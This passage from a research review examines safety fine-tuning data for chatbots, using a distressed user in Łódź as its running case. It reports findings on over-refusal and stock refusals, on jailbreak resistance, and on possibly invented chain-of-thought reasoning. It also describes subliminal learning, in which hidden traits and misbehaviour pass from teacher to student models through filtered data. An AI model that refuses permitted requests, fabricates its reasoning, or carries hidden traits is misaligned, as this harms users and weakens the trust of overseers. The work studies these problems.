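A grader with access to the policy then filtered the results. OpenAI removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model to produce $z$ and $y$ from $x$ alone. This is context distillation, except that some of the policy remains in the training example, because the chain of thought refers to it. In principle, a model trained this way can recall a rule and apply it to a request unlike any of its training examples.

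For the user in Łódź, an invented chain of thought might read:

> "No point in going on" could refer to the applications or to suicide. The policy covers a message like this even if it has a harmless reading, so I should ask directly. The user said they live in Poland, so an American number won't help.

The reply itself could be the second draft from earlier. The added reasoning shows the model why the reply asks a question and gives a Polish number.

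After SFT, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with the same policy-aware grader. It reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and answering harmless requests, two goals that usually conflict. In one example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the message and checks it against the policy in its chain of thought, then refuses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 can reason at length before it answers and GPT-4o can't.

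The ablations are more relevant to that question. The paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, reports without giving numbers that SFT on the policy-based reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined how it reasoned. This fits Mu and colleagues' finding that, with ordinary replies, SFT examples and a rule-based reward each helped and the combination did best.

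A visible chain of thought also lets a reviewer see which rule the model meant to apply. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* warns against trusting it too far, comparing it to the reflections pupils make up about their homework because a teacher will grade them. OpenAI reduces the risk of made-up reasoning by selecting for good reasoning only during supervised fine-tuning, not during reinforcement learning.

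Other researchers have built an open version. In *STAR-1* (2025), GPT-4o sorts requests into eight categories, and software attaches the policy for each category, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then writes the reasoning and the answer. The researchers started with about 41,000 requests and ended with a training set of only about 1,000 examples. This suggests that a few thousand flagged conversations are enough for a developer to use this method.

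### Answering as far as the policy allows

When OpenAI first used deliberative alignment, the model decided whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues kept the process but changed the instruction so that the model chose among a full answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative. They called this safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5.

For example, o3 had answered the pyrotechnics request in full, but GPT-5 declined to give currents or battery types. GPT-5 instead pointed the user to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draw up a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template with the numbers left blank.

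OpenAI changed its written policy as well as its training. Under the old rules on wrongdoing, the model refused any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions. Under the new rules, the test is whether the response would make harm materially easier, for instance by helping someone fix a failed attempt. If a user clearly states an intention to hurt people, the model refuses to give even general information that it would give to anyone else.

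In reinforcement learning, one grader scored how safe each reply was, and another scored how helpful it was. OpenAI multiplied the two:

$$r = h \cdot s, \qquad 0 \le h, s \le 1$$

A detailed answer with helpfulness $h = 1$ and safety $s = 0.2$ earns 0.2, and a curt refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1. A careful overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6, more than either. A reply can also earn credit for helpfulness by serving the user's wellbeing without doing what was asked. Multiplying the scores is stricter than adding them, as Mu and colleagues did, because a reply with a safety score of zero earns zero however helpful it is.

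Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which is a less controlled comparison. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Training | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
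| Matched pair | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe-completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is large, and a grader that shares OpenAI's views can't explain it, because the reviewers used their own judgement. The unsafe replies also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 43% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's. In the matched pair, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although the researchers think those failures were probably less serious.

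OpenAI changed both the SFT examples and the reward, so the results don't show how much the written responses contributed. The breakdown by topic covers wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and private information, but not self-harm. A partial answer is an obvious improvement for someone curious about car theft, but it is less clear what it would mean for the user in Łódź, who hasn't asked for anything.

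### Several models working on one response

A developer without a strong reasoning model can have several weaker ones correct each other. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a process of this kind from Amazon called AIDSAFE:

1. A model lists what the user might want, including both harmless and harmful intentions.
2. It writes some reasoning and a first response, with five short policies in its prompt.
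3. Two agents (here, instances of the same model) take turns to correct the reasoning and the response, until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.
4. Another instance, the refiner, removes reasoning that is repetitive, misleading or inconsistent with the policies.

In the first step, before any draft exists, the model considers what the person may have meant. This would suit the user in Łódź, whose message has two possible meanings. With critique and revision, the model is instead asked to find a fault in an existing draft.

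The researchers used Mixtral 8x22B, an open model without special training in reasoning, to write responses to 5,000 safety prompts, and added 5,000 general ones. They then fine-tuned two small models and compared them with versions trained on the safe responses that came with the prompts. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Mistral 7B: before | Existing responses | AIDSAFE | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Existing responses | AIDSAFE |
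|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, similar prompts | 76.0 | 79.6 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| Safe replies, real users' prompts | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
| Safe replies, jailbreaks | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| General knowledge | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

The safety gains are large, especially on jailbreaks, which were not in the training data. The losses are also larger than the paper's phrase "minimal regression" suggests. Qwen, which was already safe on ordinary prompts, lost 15 points on general knowledge. Training on the older responses made it much less safe, so a poor set of replacements can be worse than none. Retraining a good model on text from a weaker one is very risky.

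Discussion between agents improved the reasoning much more than the replies. A grader used a five-point scale to score how well each followed the policies. The reasoning scored 4.27, up from 3.85 with a single pass by the same model, and the replies scored 4.91, up from 4.85. Models trained on the single-pass data were about as safe as those trained on the discussion data, but they refused more harmless requests. Kumarage and colleagues think the single-pass models had learned a shallow version of the policies. If so, better reasoning is worth producing even when the replies are nearly indistinguishable to a reader.

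The researchers also wanted preference pairs, but after SFT even the lowest-ranked samples followed the policies well, which left little contrast to learn from. To get worse replies, they used an "ear-whisperer", a model that adds false beliefs to the trained model's prompt. A developer with flagged replies can use those real failures instead.

### Adding cases to the rules

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that a model trained on rules written like a legal code can become too strict, or unreliable when a request doesn't fit the rules. Its method, CADA, pairs simpler rules with worked cases. The model then generates its own reasoning about safety and learns from it by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that, compared with rules alone, CADA reduced harmful output and needless refusals and improved resistance to attacks, while preserving usefulness.

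Adding two worked examples to the invented policy could settle whether "the job search can wait for today" counts as self-improvement advice. The examples could come from approved human replies, and supplying them may be a better use of a clinician's time than writing yet another reply of the same kind.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models. This may be a problem that neither rules nor cases can fix.

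### When the policy is wrong

A model that follows a policy closely will also follow its mistakes. For example, the policy that Mu and colleagues used for gentle refusals could lead a model to respond badly to the user in Łódź. They describe it as a simplified example that doesn't reflect any real policy. Some of its rules make sense for people who ask about methods of suicide, but it applies the same rules to people who only say that they want to die.

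| Preference in the example policy | Likely effect on the human writer's reply |
|---|---|
| Don't ask for information | Counts against asking whether the user is thinking of suicide |
| Don't provide resources | Counts against the Polish crisis line |
| Don't use urgent wording | Counts against "please call 112 now" |
| Say that you can't help with the request | Favours a refusal, although the user has requested nothing |

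In one of the study's tests, a user asked how to kill themselves. The reply marked as ideal was sympathetic and suggested a mental health professional, but it gave no contact details and ended "Unfortunately, I cannot help with that request." The rule against giving resources may have been meant to prevent replies from offering US hotlines to users in other countries, but it also prevented them from offering anyone a hotline. A rule requiring services to suit the user's country would prevent the same mistake while still allowing replies to include a hotline.

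Rules can also contradict each other. If one line of a policy requires a crisis number and another forbids phone numbers, no response can satisfy both, and the model will keep resampling indefinitely. The developer should limit the number of attempts and send the remaining conversations to a person. Those conversations are worth reading closely because they are the most likely to show where the policy needs another clause.

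Gaps in a policy are harder to find because a response can pass every existing check. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that the refiner could miss gaps and biases in their policies. They also found that a model with strict safety training may refuse to discuss the harmful request at all, which leaves nothing to check. Both OpenAI studies avoided this by writing the responses with models trained only for helpfulness.

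### When the classifier picks the wrong rules

Suppose the classifier labels the last message from Łódź as a question about job applications. Software looks up the response type, which is "comply". The model writes a tip about splitting the day into 25-minute blocks, and the grader confirms that it is polite, relevant and helpful. The developer then trains on almost the same reply that a user or reviewer had flagged.

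Later steps would not catch a wrong category, because the grader uses the category it receives. One easy safeguard is to have a second classifier check whether any other category could apply, and to send disagreements to a person. Another is to compare the new response with the flagged one. If they are nearly identical, either the flag or the category is wrong.

Classifiers make such mistakes fairly often. In the study of Rule Based Rewards, people agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, 90% of the brief-refusal labels and 96% of the gentle-refusal labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, and their own labels matched the model's on 78 of 100 prompts. Some of these disagreements will be reasonable differences over hard cases, but the pipeline treats its one label as certain.

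Categories can also overlap. *STAR-1* gives the example of a request for a deceptive email to steal someone's banking details, which the classifier puts in the privacy category. That is defensible, but rules written to protect personal data may not cover fraud. *STAR-1* allows a request to have more than one category, which seems wise if someone has decided which rule takes priority in a conflict.

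### When the grader is wrong

The largest grader that Mu and colleagues tested averaged about 93.6% accuracy across the 21 statements, while the next largest averaged 74.8%. Even the largest was less accurate on some statements that matter for distressed users. For example, it scored 86.2% on whether a reply suggests specific solutions, a statement close to the invented rule against self-improvement advice. The researchers had tuned the grader's prompts on labelled replies of this kind, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

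Rejecting a good response only costs another attempt. Accepting a bad one puts it in the training data, and resampling makes this more likely. Suppose a share $q$ of the model's drafts are good, and the grader passes a good draft with probability $a$ and a bad one with probability $b$. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted response is bad is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,b}{q\,a + (1-q)\,b}$$

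If a grader passes 95% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, a model that gets 70% of drafts right will end up with a bad response in about 8% of conversations. If the model gets only 20% right, the figure rises to 46%. The grader's approval is therefore least reliable on the conversations the model finds hardest, which are often the ones that led to flagged replies.

A single model grader repeats its mistakes, whereas different people tend to make different ones. If the grader assumes that anyone writing in English can call 988, it will make that mistake in every English conversation with a user in Poland, India or Kenya, and the trained model will learn it as a rule. The annotators who preferred the US hotline made the same assumption, but other annotators might have noticed the mistake.

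A developer can also miss such errors by using the same grader to test the finished model. Mu and colleagues based their automated scores partly on the statements used in training, and ran human evaluations as a safeguard. The rule-trained model scored 94.0% for safety in the automated evaluation and 97.3% in the human evaluation, which used different prompts. A separate grader helps but doesn't remove the problem, because the conclusion can depend on which grader the developer picks, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found.

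A random sample of accepted responses will contain mostly easy cases. Reviewers would find more errors by starting with the conversations that took the most attempts to pass, because a response that passes after many failures is more likely to be a bad one that the grader accepted by mistake.

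## How closely the response matches the model being trained

Two replacement responses can have the same content and pass every policy check, yet train the model differently. SFT most strongly affects words the model would rarely have produced, and some of the resulting change is unrelated to safety. If a clinician writes a good reply to the user in Łódź, the model learns the clinician's writing style along with the question about suicide.

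### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure this mismatch with perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a conversation $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The negative of the sum is the SFT loss. Dividing the loss by $T$ gives the average per token, and exponentiating that average gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 1, while 10 means that its average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

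Suppose that two authors begin the reply to the user in Łódź with equally sympathetic openings and that each word is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Opening | Probability of each token | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| That sounds really exhausting | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| What a rotten slog | 0.1, 0.5, 0.05, 0.4 | 0.001 | 5.6 |

SFT pushes on each token by one minus its probability. Over the four tokens, these pushes add up to 1.4 for the first opening and 2.95 for the second. The extra push makes the model more likely to write "rotten" and "slog", which has no benefit.

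Text from chatbots tends to have lower perplexity than text from people. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compares personal narratives with versions rewritten by three chatbots, using GPT-2, a small, old model, to measure perplexity. The originals averaged 22.8, while GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 17.7, Claude Sonnet's 20.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 21.8. The rewrites were more predictable even to an unrelated model, though Gemini's only slightly. A developer would need to measure perplexity with the model it is about to train, because text that is predictable to one model may be less predictable to another.

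On-policy text is sampled from the model being trained. It usually has low perplexity because sampling mostly picks tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Text from people and other models is off-policy, but it can also have low perplexity if it is written plainly. Text sampled from the model with safety instructions in its prompt is somewhere between on-policy and off-policy, because those instructions are absent during training.

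*ThinkSafe* includes a formula for how far a set of safe responses lies from the model's own habits. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for whole replies, $\alpha$ the share of its replies that pass a safety filter, and $p^{+}$ its probabilities among the replies that pass. If the developer trains on responses drawn from some other source $r$, all of which pass the filter, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

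The first term comes from ruling out unsafe replies, so it applies no matter who writes the replacements. If only 20% of the model's replies pass, it is 1.61. The second term is zero only when the developer trains on the model's own safe replies in the proportions the model produces them. Using an outside author increases the second term, whether that author is larger or smaller than the model. Instructing the model to refuse also increases it by changing which safe replies are common, but produces many more safe replies to train on.

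The formula measures only how much the developer is trying to change the model. Correcting bad behavior may require a large change, and the researchers acknowledge that the distance alone doesn't determine how well the trained model performs.

### The same content in the model's own words

The most direct test would take one set of safe responses, change only the wording, and train a model on each version. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They took three published sets of safety examples, each with reasoning and a reply, and had s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reword them. When a rewording was too long or turned into commentary on the task, they kept the original. They then trained s1.1-7B on either the original or the reworded set.

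Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe replies to 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the percentages afterwards.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe replies, original wording | Safe replies, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
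| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The wording had little effect on safety but a large effect on reasoning. As the researchers replaced more of the original text with reworded text, the model kept more of its reasoning ability. Ten examples were also enough to get effective refusals. If so few examples can bring out safe behaviour, much of what a model learns from thousands of them may be their style.

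However, the original and reworded responses did not have exactly the same content. DirectRefusal repeats the same short piece of reasoning, and a reasoning model asked to put it naturally may well expand it. Some of the 30-point gain could therefore come from fuller reasoning rather than more familiar wording. Rewording STAR-1, which already contains careful reasoning, gained only 3.4 points. The study also used a single model.

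*ThinkSafe* offers a looser comparison across model sizes. It compares Qwen3 models trained on their own filtered replies with ones trained on SafeChain, an earlier set with the same prompts but responses from a larger teacher. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, SafeChain cut the average reasoning score from 45.0% to 39.9%, while the model's own replies cut it only to 44.0%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, SafeChain barely lowered the score (74.5% to 73.9%), but harmful replies on one test rose from 8% to 41%. So a larger model may keep its abilities when trained on text from another source without becoming safer.

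For a developer choosing between clinicians and a model, the most important test would compare human-written safety responses with the same responses in the model's words. Nobody appears to have published one. The nearest evidence is from mathematics and programming. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compares several sources of answers for training a Mistral model. When trained on the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 44.2% right. It got 50.2% when trained on the same solutions reworded, and 62% when trained on GPT-4's solutions. On algebra, the figures were 19.4%, 23.8% and 32.4%. In both subjects, rewording closed about a third of the gap between the supplied solutions and GPT-4's, and something else in GPT-4's answers, perhaps clearer steps, accounted for the rest. On a programming test,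 rewording made the result slightly worse.

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) is an early source for the idea that a model learns better from wording familiar to it. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of a more capable writer, the researchers had Mistral-7B rewrite reference answers, using two of its own correct answers as style examples.

A rewriting model that is closer in style to the model being trained can still produce worse training data. For *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), researchers had Llama 2 chat models of different sizes rewrite the same web text, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the results. The 7-billion-parameter rewriter should have been the closer match in style, but its rewrites produced a worse model than those from the 70-billion-parameter rewriter. The researchers suggest that the rewriter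 needs enough knowledge to organise and enrich the text.

A developer can get some of both advantages by having a clinician or a strong model decide what the reply should contain, then asking the model being trained to reword it. The reworded reply has to go through the policy checks again, because a small model could easily turn "are you thinking about ending your life?" into "are you feeling low?", which is closer to its usual wording but much less useful.

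### Preference pairs with two authors

In training on preference pairs, it matters how much the two responses differ from each other, as well as how much they differ from what the model would write. The chatbot wrote the flagged reply, but a person or another model may have written the replacement, so direct preference optimization (DPO) may teach the model little more than the difference in style.

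Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this on six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts and trained each model on them with DPO. To test the models, they gave each one 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o score the replies for harm from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 5. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for three of the models and the average for all six.

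| Preferred response | Rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14.3 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Existing dataset | Existing dataset | 27 | 25 | 41 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger open model | Model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 54.8 |
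| Existing dataset | Model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 56.5 |

For all six models, pairs made entirely from the model's own replies gave the lowest rate of successful attacks. Pairing GPT-4o's reply with the model's own led to nearly four times as many successful attacks on average. The source of the pairs had little effect on scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety better from their own outputs than from those of stronger models or people. Their study doesn't support the claim about people, because it contains no human-written safety responses. People chose the preferred responses in the existing dataset, but versions of a model called Alpaca wrote them.

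Unfamiliar preferred responses also seem to do more harm when they are paired with the model's own replies as the rejected responses. The table's third and last rows use the same preferred responses. When the rejected responses also came from the dataset, 25.7% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers replaced those rejected responses with the model's own replies, the rate more than doubled. The preferred text was equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the increase must have come from the new pairing.

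Wang and colleagues think that mismatched pairs let the model take a shortcut. The DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when one reply in each pair came from GPT-4o, but it stayed fairly high and fell slowly when both came from the model itself. The researchers also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's replies from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores overlapped when both replies came from the same model. If such a simple classifier can sort the pairs, DPO can lower its loss by making the model sound more like GPT-4o, without making it any safer.

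Attack rates were lowest when the two responses in a pair were moderately separable. Pairs that were very hard to separate did worse, probably because two nearly indistinguishable responses may not differ in safety at all.

The researchers couldn't identify the style feature responsible, so the shortcut explanation is plausible but unproven. The pairs in the table's last row gave an attack rate of 51% in this experiment. Matching the lengths of the two responses lowered the rate only to 49%, removing stray formatting raised it to 60%, and matching the responses' relevance gave 53%.

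Another possible explanation is the way the rejected responses were chosen. In the last three rows, the researchers labelled the model's own reply as the rejected one whatever it contained. The models had just trained on 50,000 safety examples, so many of those replies may have been safe, and DPO would then have trained the model away from safe behaviour. In the top two rows, a reward model picked both the best and the worst response, so the fairest comparison is between those two. The model's own replies still did better there for all six models, but by 8 points on average instead of 40. With 100 test prompts, the smaller differences for individual models could be due to chance.

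The result also depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, pairs from all 11 models did at least as well as the model's own pairs every time. This method may count safe replies as successful attacks if they lack those phrases, so GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable.

A developer with flagged replies is in a better position than the last three rows suggest, because a reviewer has already confirmed that each rejected reply is bad. The two-author problem remains, but a minimal revision avoids much of it. For a reply that isn't worth revising, such as the productivity tip, the developer can sample several new replies from the chatbot, with the policy in its prompt, and use the best one as the preferred response.

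### Stock refusals

A response can also match the model poorly because it is formulaic. Many chatbots answer harmful requests with nearly the same sentence each time. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that half of Llama 3 8B's replies to 1,000 harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless requests appeared in only about 1% of replies. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, who ran the study, argue that such refusals are unlike the rest of the model's language, so the model learns them quickly and loses them easily.

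In one experiment, a model was trained to answer every harmful request with a fixed refusal, and this was compared with training it to answer with an unrelated fixed sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, so learning to refuse looked much like learning to repeat any arbitrary string.

They also measured the gradient, the direction and size of the change that a training example would make to the model. A larger gradient norm, or length, means a bigger change.

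| Target response | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Response tied to the request | 1.23 | 7.3 |

A loss of 1.23 per token corresponds to a perplexity of 3.4, and a loss of 6.74 to about 850. The fixed refusal required eight times as large a change as a response that addressed the request. These figures come from only four prompts and one part of the network, and the responses differed in length. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length, familiar wording and relevance to the request.

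They then tested whether models stayed safe after further training. They trained three base models (pretrained but not trained for chat) on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. The safe responses were fixed refusals, ordinary replies from the chat version of the same model, or request-specific replies that explained why the request was harmful. After testing the models, they trained them on another 10,000 harmless examples and tested them again. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after that extra training.

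| Model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary chat replies | Request-specific replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

For all three models, training on request-specific replies gave the safest version both before and after the extra training. The safety did not last, however, because more than half of the replies were harmful after the extra training. Qwen's harmful-reply rate rose slightly more with request-specific replies (30 points) than with fixed refusals (26 points), and the request-specific version remained safer only because it started from a lower rate. The advantage over ordinary chat replies was also much smaller, at 3 to 8 points after the extra training.

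The gains were even smaller with DPO. The researchers compared pairs built from 50 of the model's own replies to each prompt with pairs from an existing dataset.

| Model | Dataset's pairs | Pairs from the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 → 75.4 | 0.2 → 71.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3 → 86.8 | 58.1 → 84.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6 → 48.5 | 3.5 → 45.8 |

After further training, the model's own replies were ahead by only 2 to 4 points. An early test can be misleading. Both versions of Mistral, for example, gave almost no harmful replies after DPO, but gave them to more than 70% of requests after some ordinary training on harmless examples.

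Perplexity only partly predicted how much safety a model lost. Within each SFT setting, models whose safe replies had lower perplexity under the original model tended to lose less safety, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Across all settings combined, the correlation was only 0.28. Below a perplexity of about 3, further reductions brought little benefit. For Qwen, the model trained on ordinary chat replies had slightly lower perplexity than the one trained on request-specific replies (2.37 against 2.52) but was less safe. Perplexity is therefore useful for spotting responses that are far from the model's normal language, but the response with the lowest score isn't always the best choice.

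Both considerations favour responding to what the user in Łódź wrote. "I'm sorry you're feeling this way, but I can't help with that" would be a bad answer, and on this evidence the model might also lose that learned response more easily.

### Learning from another model

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to let the model being trained write the response and have a safer teacher correct it token by token, as in on-policy context distillation. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on the teacher's own text. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had included safety material in its pretraining. The student, SmolLM2, was the same size and had ordinary pretraining.

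In both versions the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, but the teacher wrote the text in the off-policy version and the student wrote it in the on-policy one. The researchers then trained every model for one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the average percentage of successful attacks on four safety tests before and after the mathematics training, and average accuracy on four general ability tests before it.

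| Training | Attacks before | Attacks after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
| SafeLM teacher, off-policy | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.51 |
| SafeLM teacher, on-policy | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |
| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.12 |

Before training on mathematics, the two students of SafeLM looked equally safe. Afterwards, attacks succeeded three times as often on the off-policy student as on the on-policy one. The researchers think this is because off-policy training never corrected the openings that the student itself wrote. They found that on-policy training lowered the probability of harmful words far more than off-policy training did at the places where the original SmolLM2 had written them.

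On-policy training was not enough by itself, since it did no better than ordinary safety training when the teacher had received only that training. The two SafeLM students also differed in more than the source of their training responses, because Shang and colleagues used the KL divergence in opposite directions for the two versions.

The benefit shrank with larger students from another model family. After the mathematics training, on-policy distillation reduced the attack success rate from 18.7% to 11.6% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 16.7% to 11.9% for one with 8 billion. SmolLM2's advantage disappeared when harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later training data. A developer would also need a teacher model like SafeLM, and so few exist that Shang and colleagues could test only one.

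Related work supports keeping some of a model's own text in its training data. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that removing self-generated examples from a teacher's training data made its general reasoning worse. *Safety for Whom?* treats the source of the responses and the limits on how far the model may change as separate choices. This seems right, because a developer can train on outside text and still limit how much the model changes.

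A more serious claim is that responses from another model can damage a chatbot's language. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) trained models by penalising harmful replies instead of supplying better ones. To reduce over-refusal, they added 3,335 harmless requests that contained alarming words, like "How to kill a Python process?", with helpful answers from the model Mixtral. Llama 7B was less safe with these examples than without them. When the researchers raised the penalty on harmful replies to compensate, it began giving answers that weren't in English.

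Lu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that text from another model caused the strange answers, as they claim. The answers appeared as they strengthened the penalty, and a strong penalty discourages certain responses without showing the model what to write instead. They didn't try the same requests with answers from people or from Llama itself. The added responses were also ordinary helpful answers, rather than replacements for unsafe ones. The result is a good reason to read a trained model's replies, but weak evidence against using another model to write the replacements.

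### Traits that pass between copies of a model

Most of this evidence favours an author close to the model being trained. But a closely matched author can also pass on traits that no reviewer would find in the text. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the original experiment:

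1. The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it that it loved owls.
2. They had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait.
3. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers without the system prompt.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to behave badly in many ways, and the students picked up that behaviour even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations.

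Number sequences are very different from replies to people in distress, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded any paraphrase that wasn't faithful to the original. They trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told it loved an animal.

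The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The content of the sentences hardly mattered, since the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures".

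This raises a concern about the remedy that Xie and colleagues proposed, because they also had a model paraphrase text and then trained the same model on the result. It is reassuring, though, that students in the comparison group, trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the insults, showed no significant change in preference. The danger comes from a copy of the chatbot that someone has altered with a prompt or further training, since an unmodified copy has no unusual trait to pass on.

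Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model processing text produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. A system prompt about cats shifts those activations in a fairly consistent direction, called a steering vector. The shift slightly changes which number the model picks next, even in a sequence unrelated to cats. A student with the same original parameters can best reproduce those small changes by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour cats.

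The researchers tested this by removing the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Undoing the learned shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. The theory also explains why subliminal learning seldom works between different models. The same preference affects each model differently, and a shift taken from the model OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences from a similarly prompted Qwen.

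Other researchers have questioned how often this would happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's parameters. It appeared only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that takes less computing power, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 13% when it had none, compared with 9% for the original model.

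Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that anything that held a student model close to its starting point made it more likely to pick up its teacher's trait. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher whose prompt said it loved cats. When training updated all the parameters, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when training used the smallest possible LoRA. A penalty on large changes to the parameters also strengthened the transfer, as did more varied training data. With enough varied data, even a full update passed on the trait. Nief and colleagues had earlier found the effect strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found it strongest at the smallest size when they used a suitable learning rate for each.

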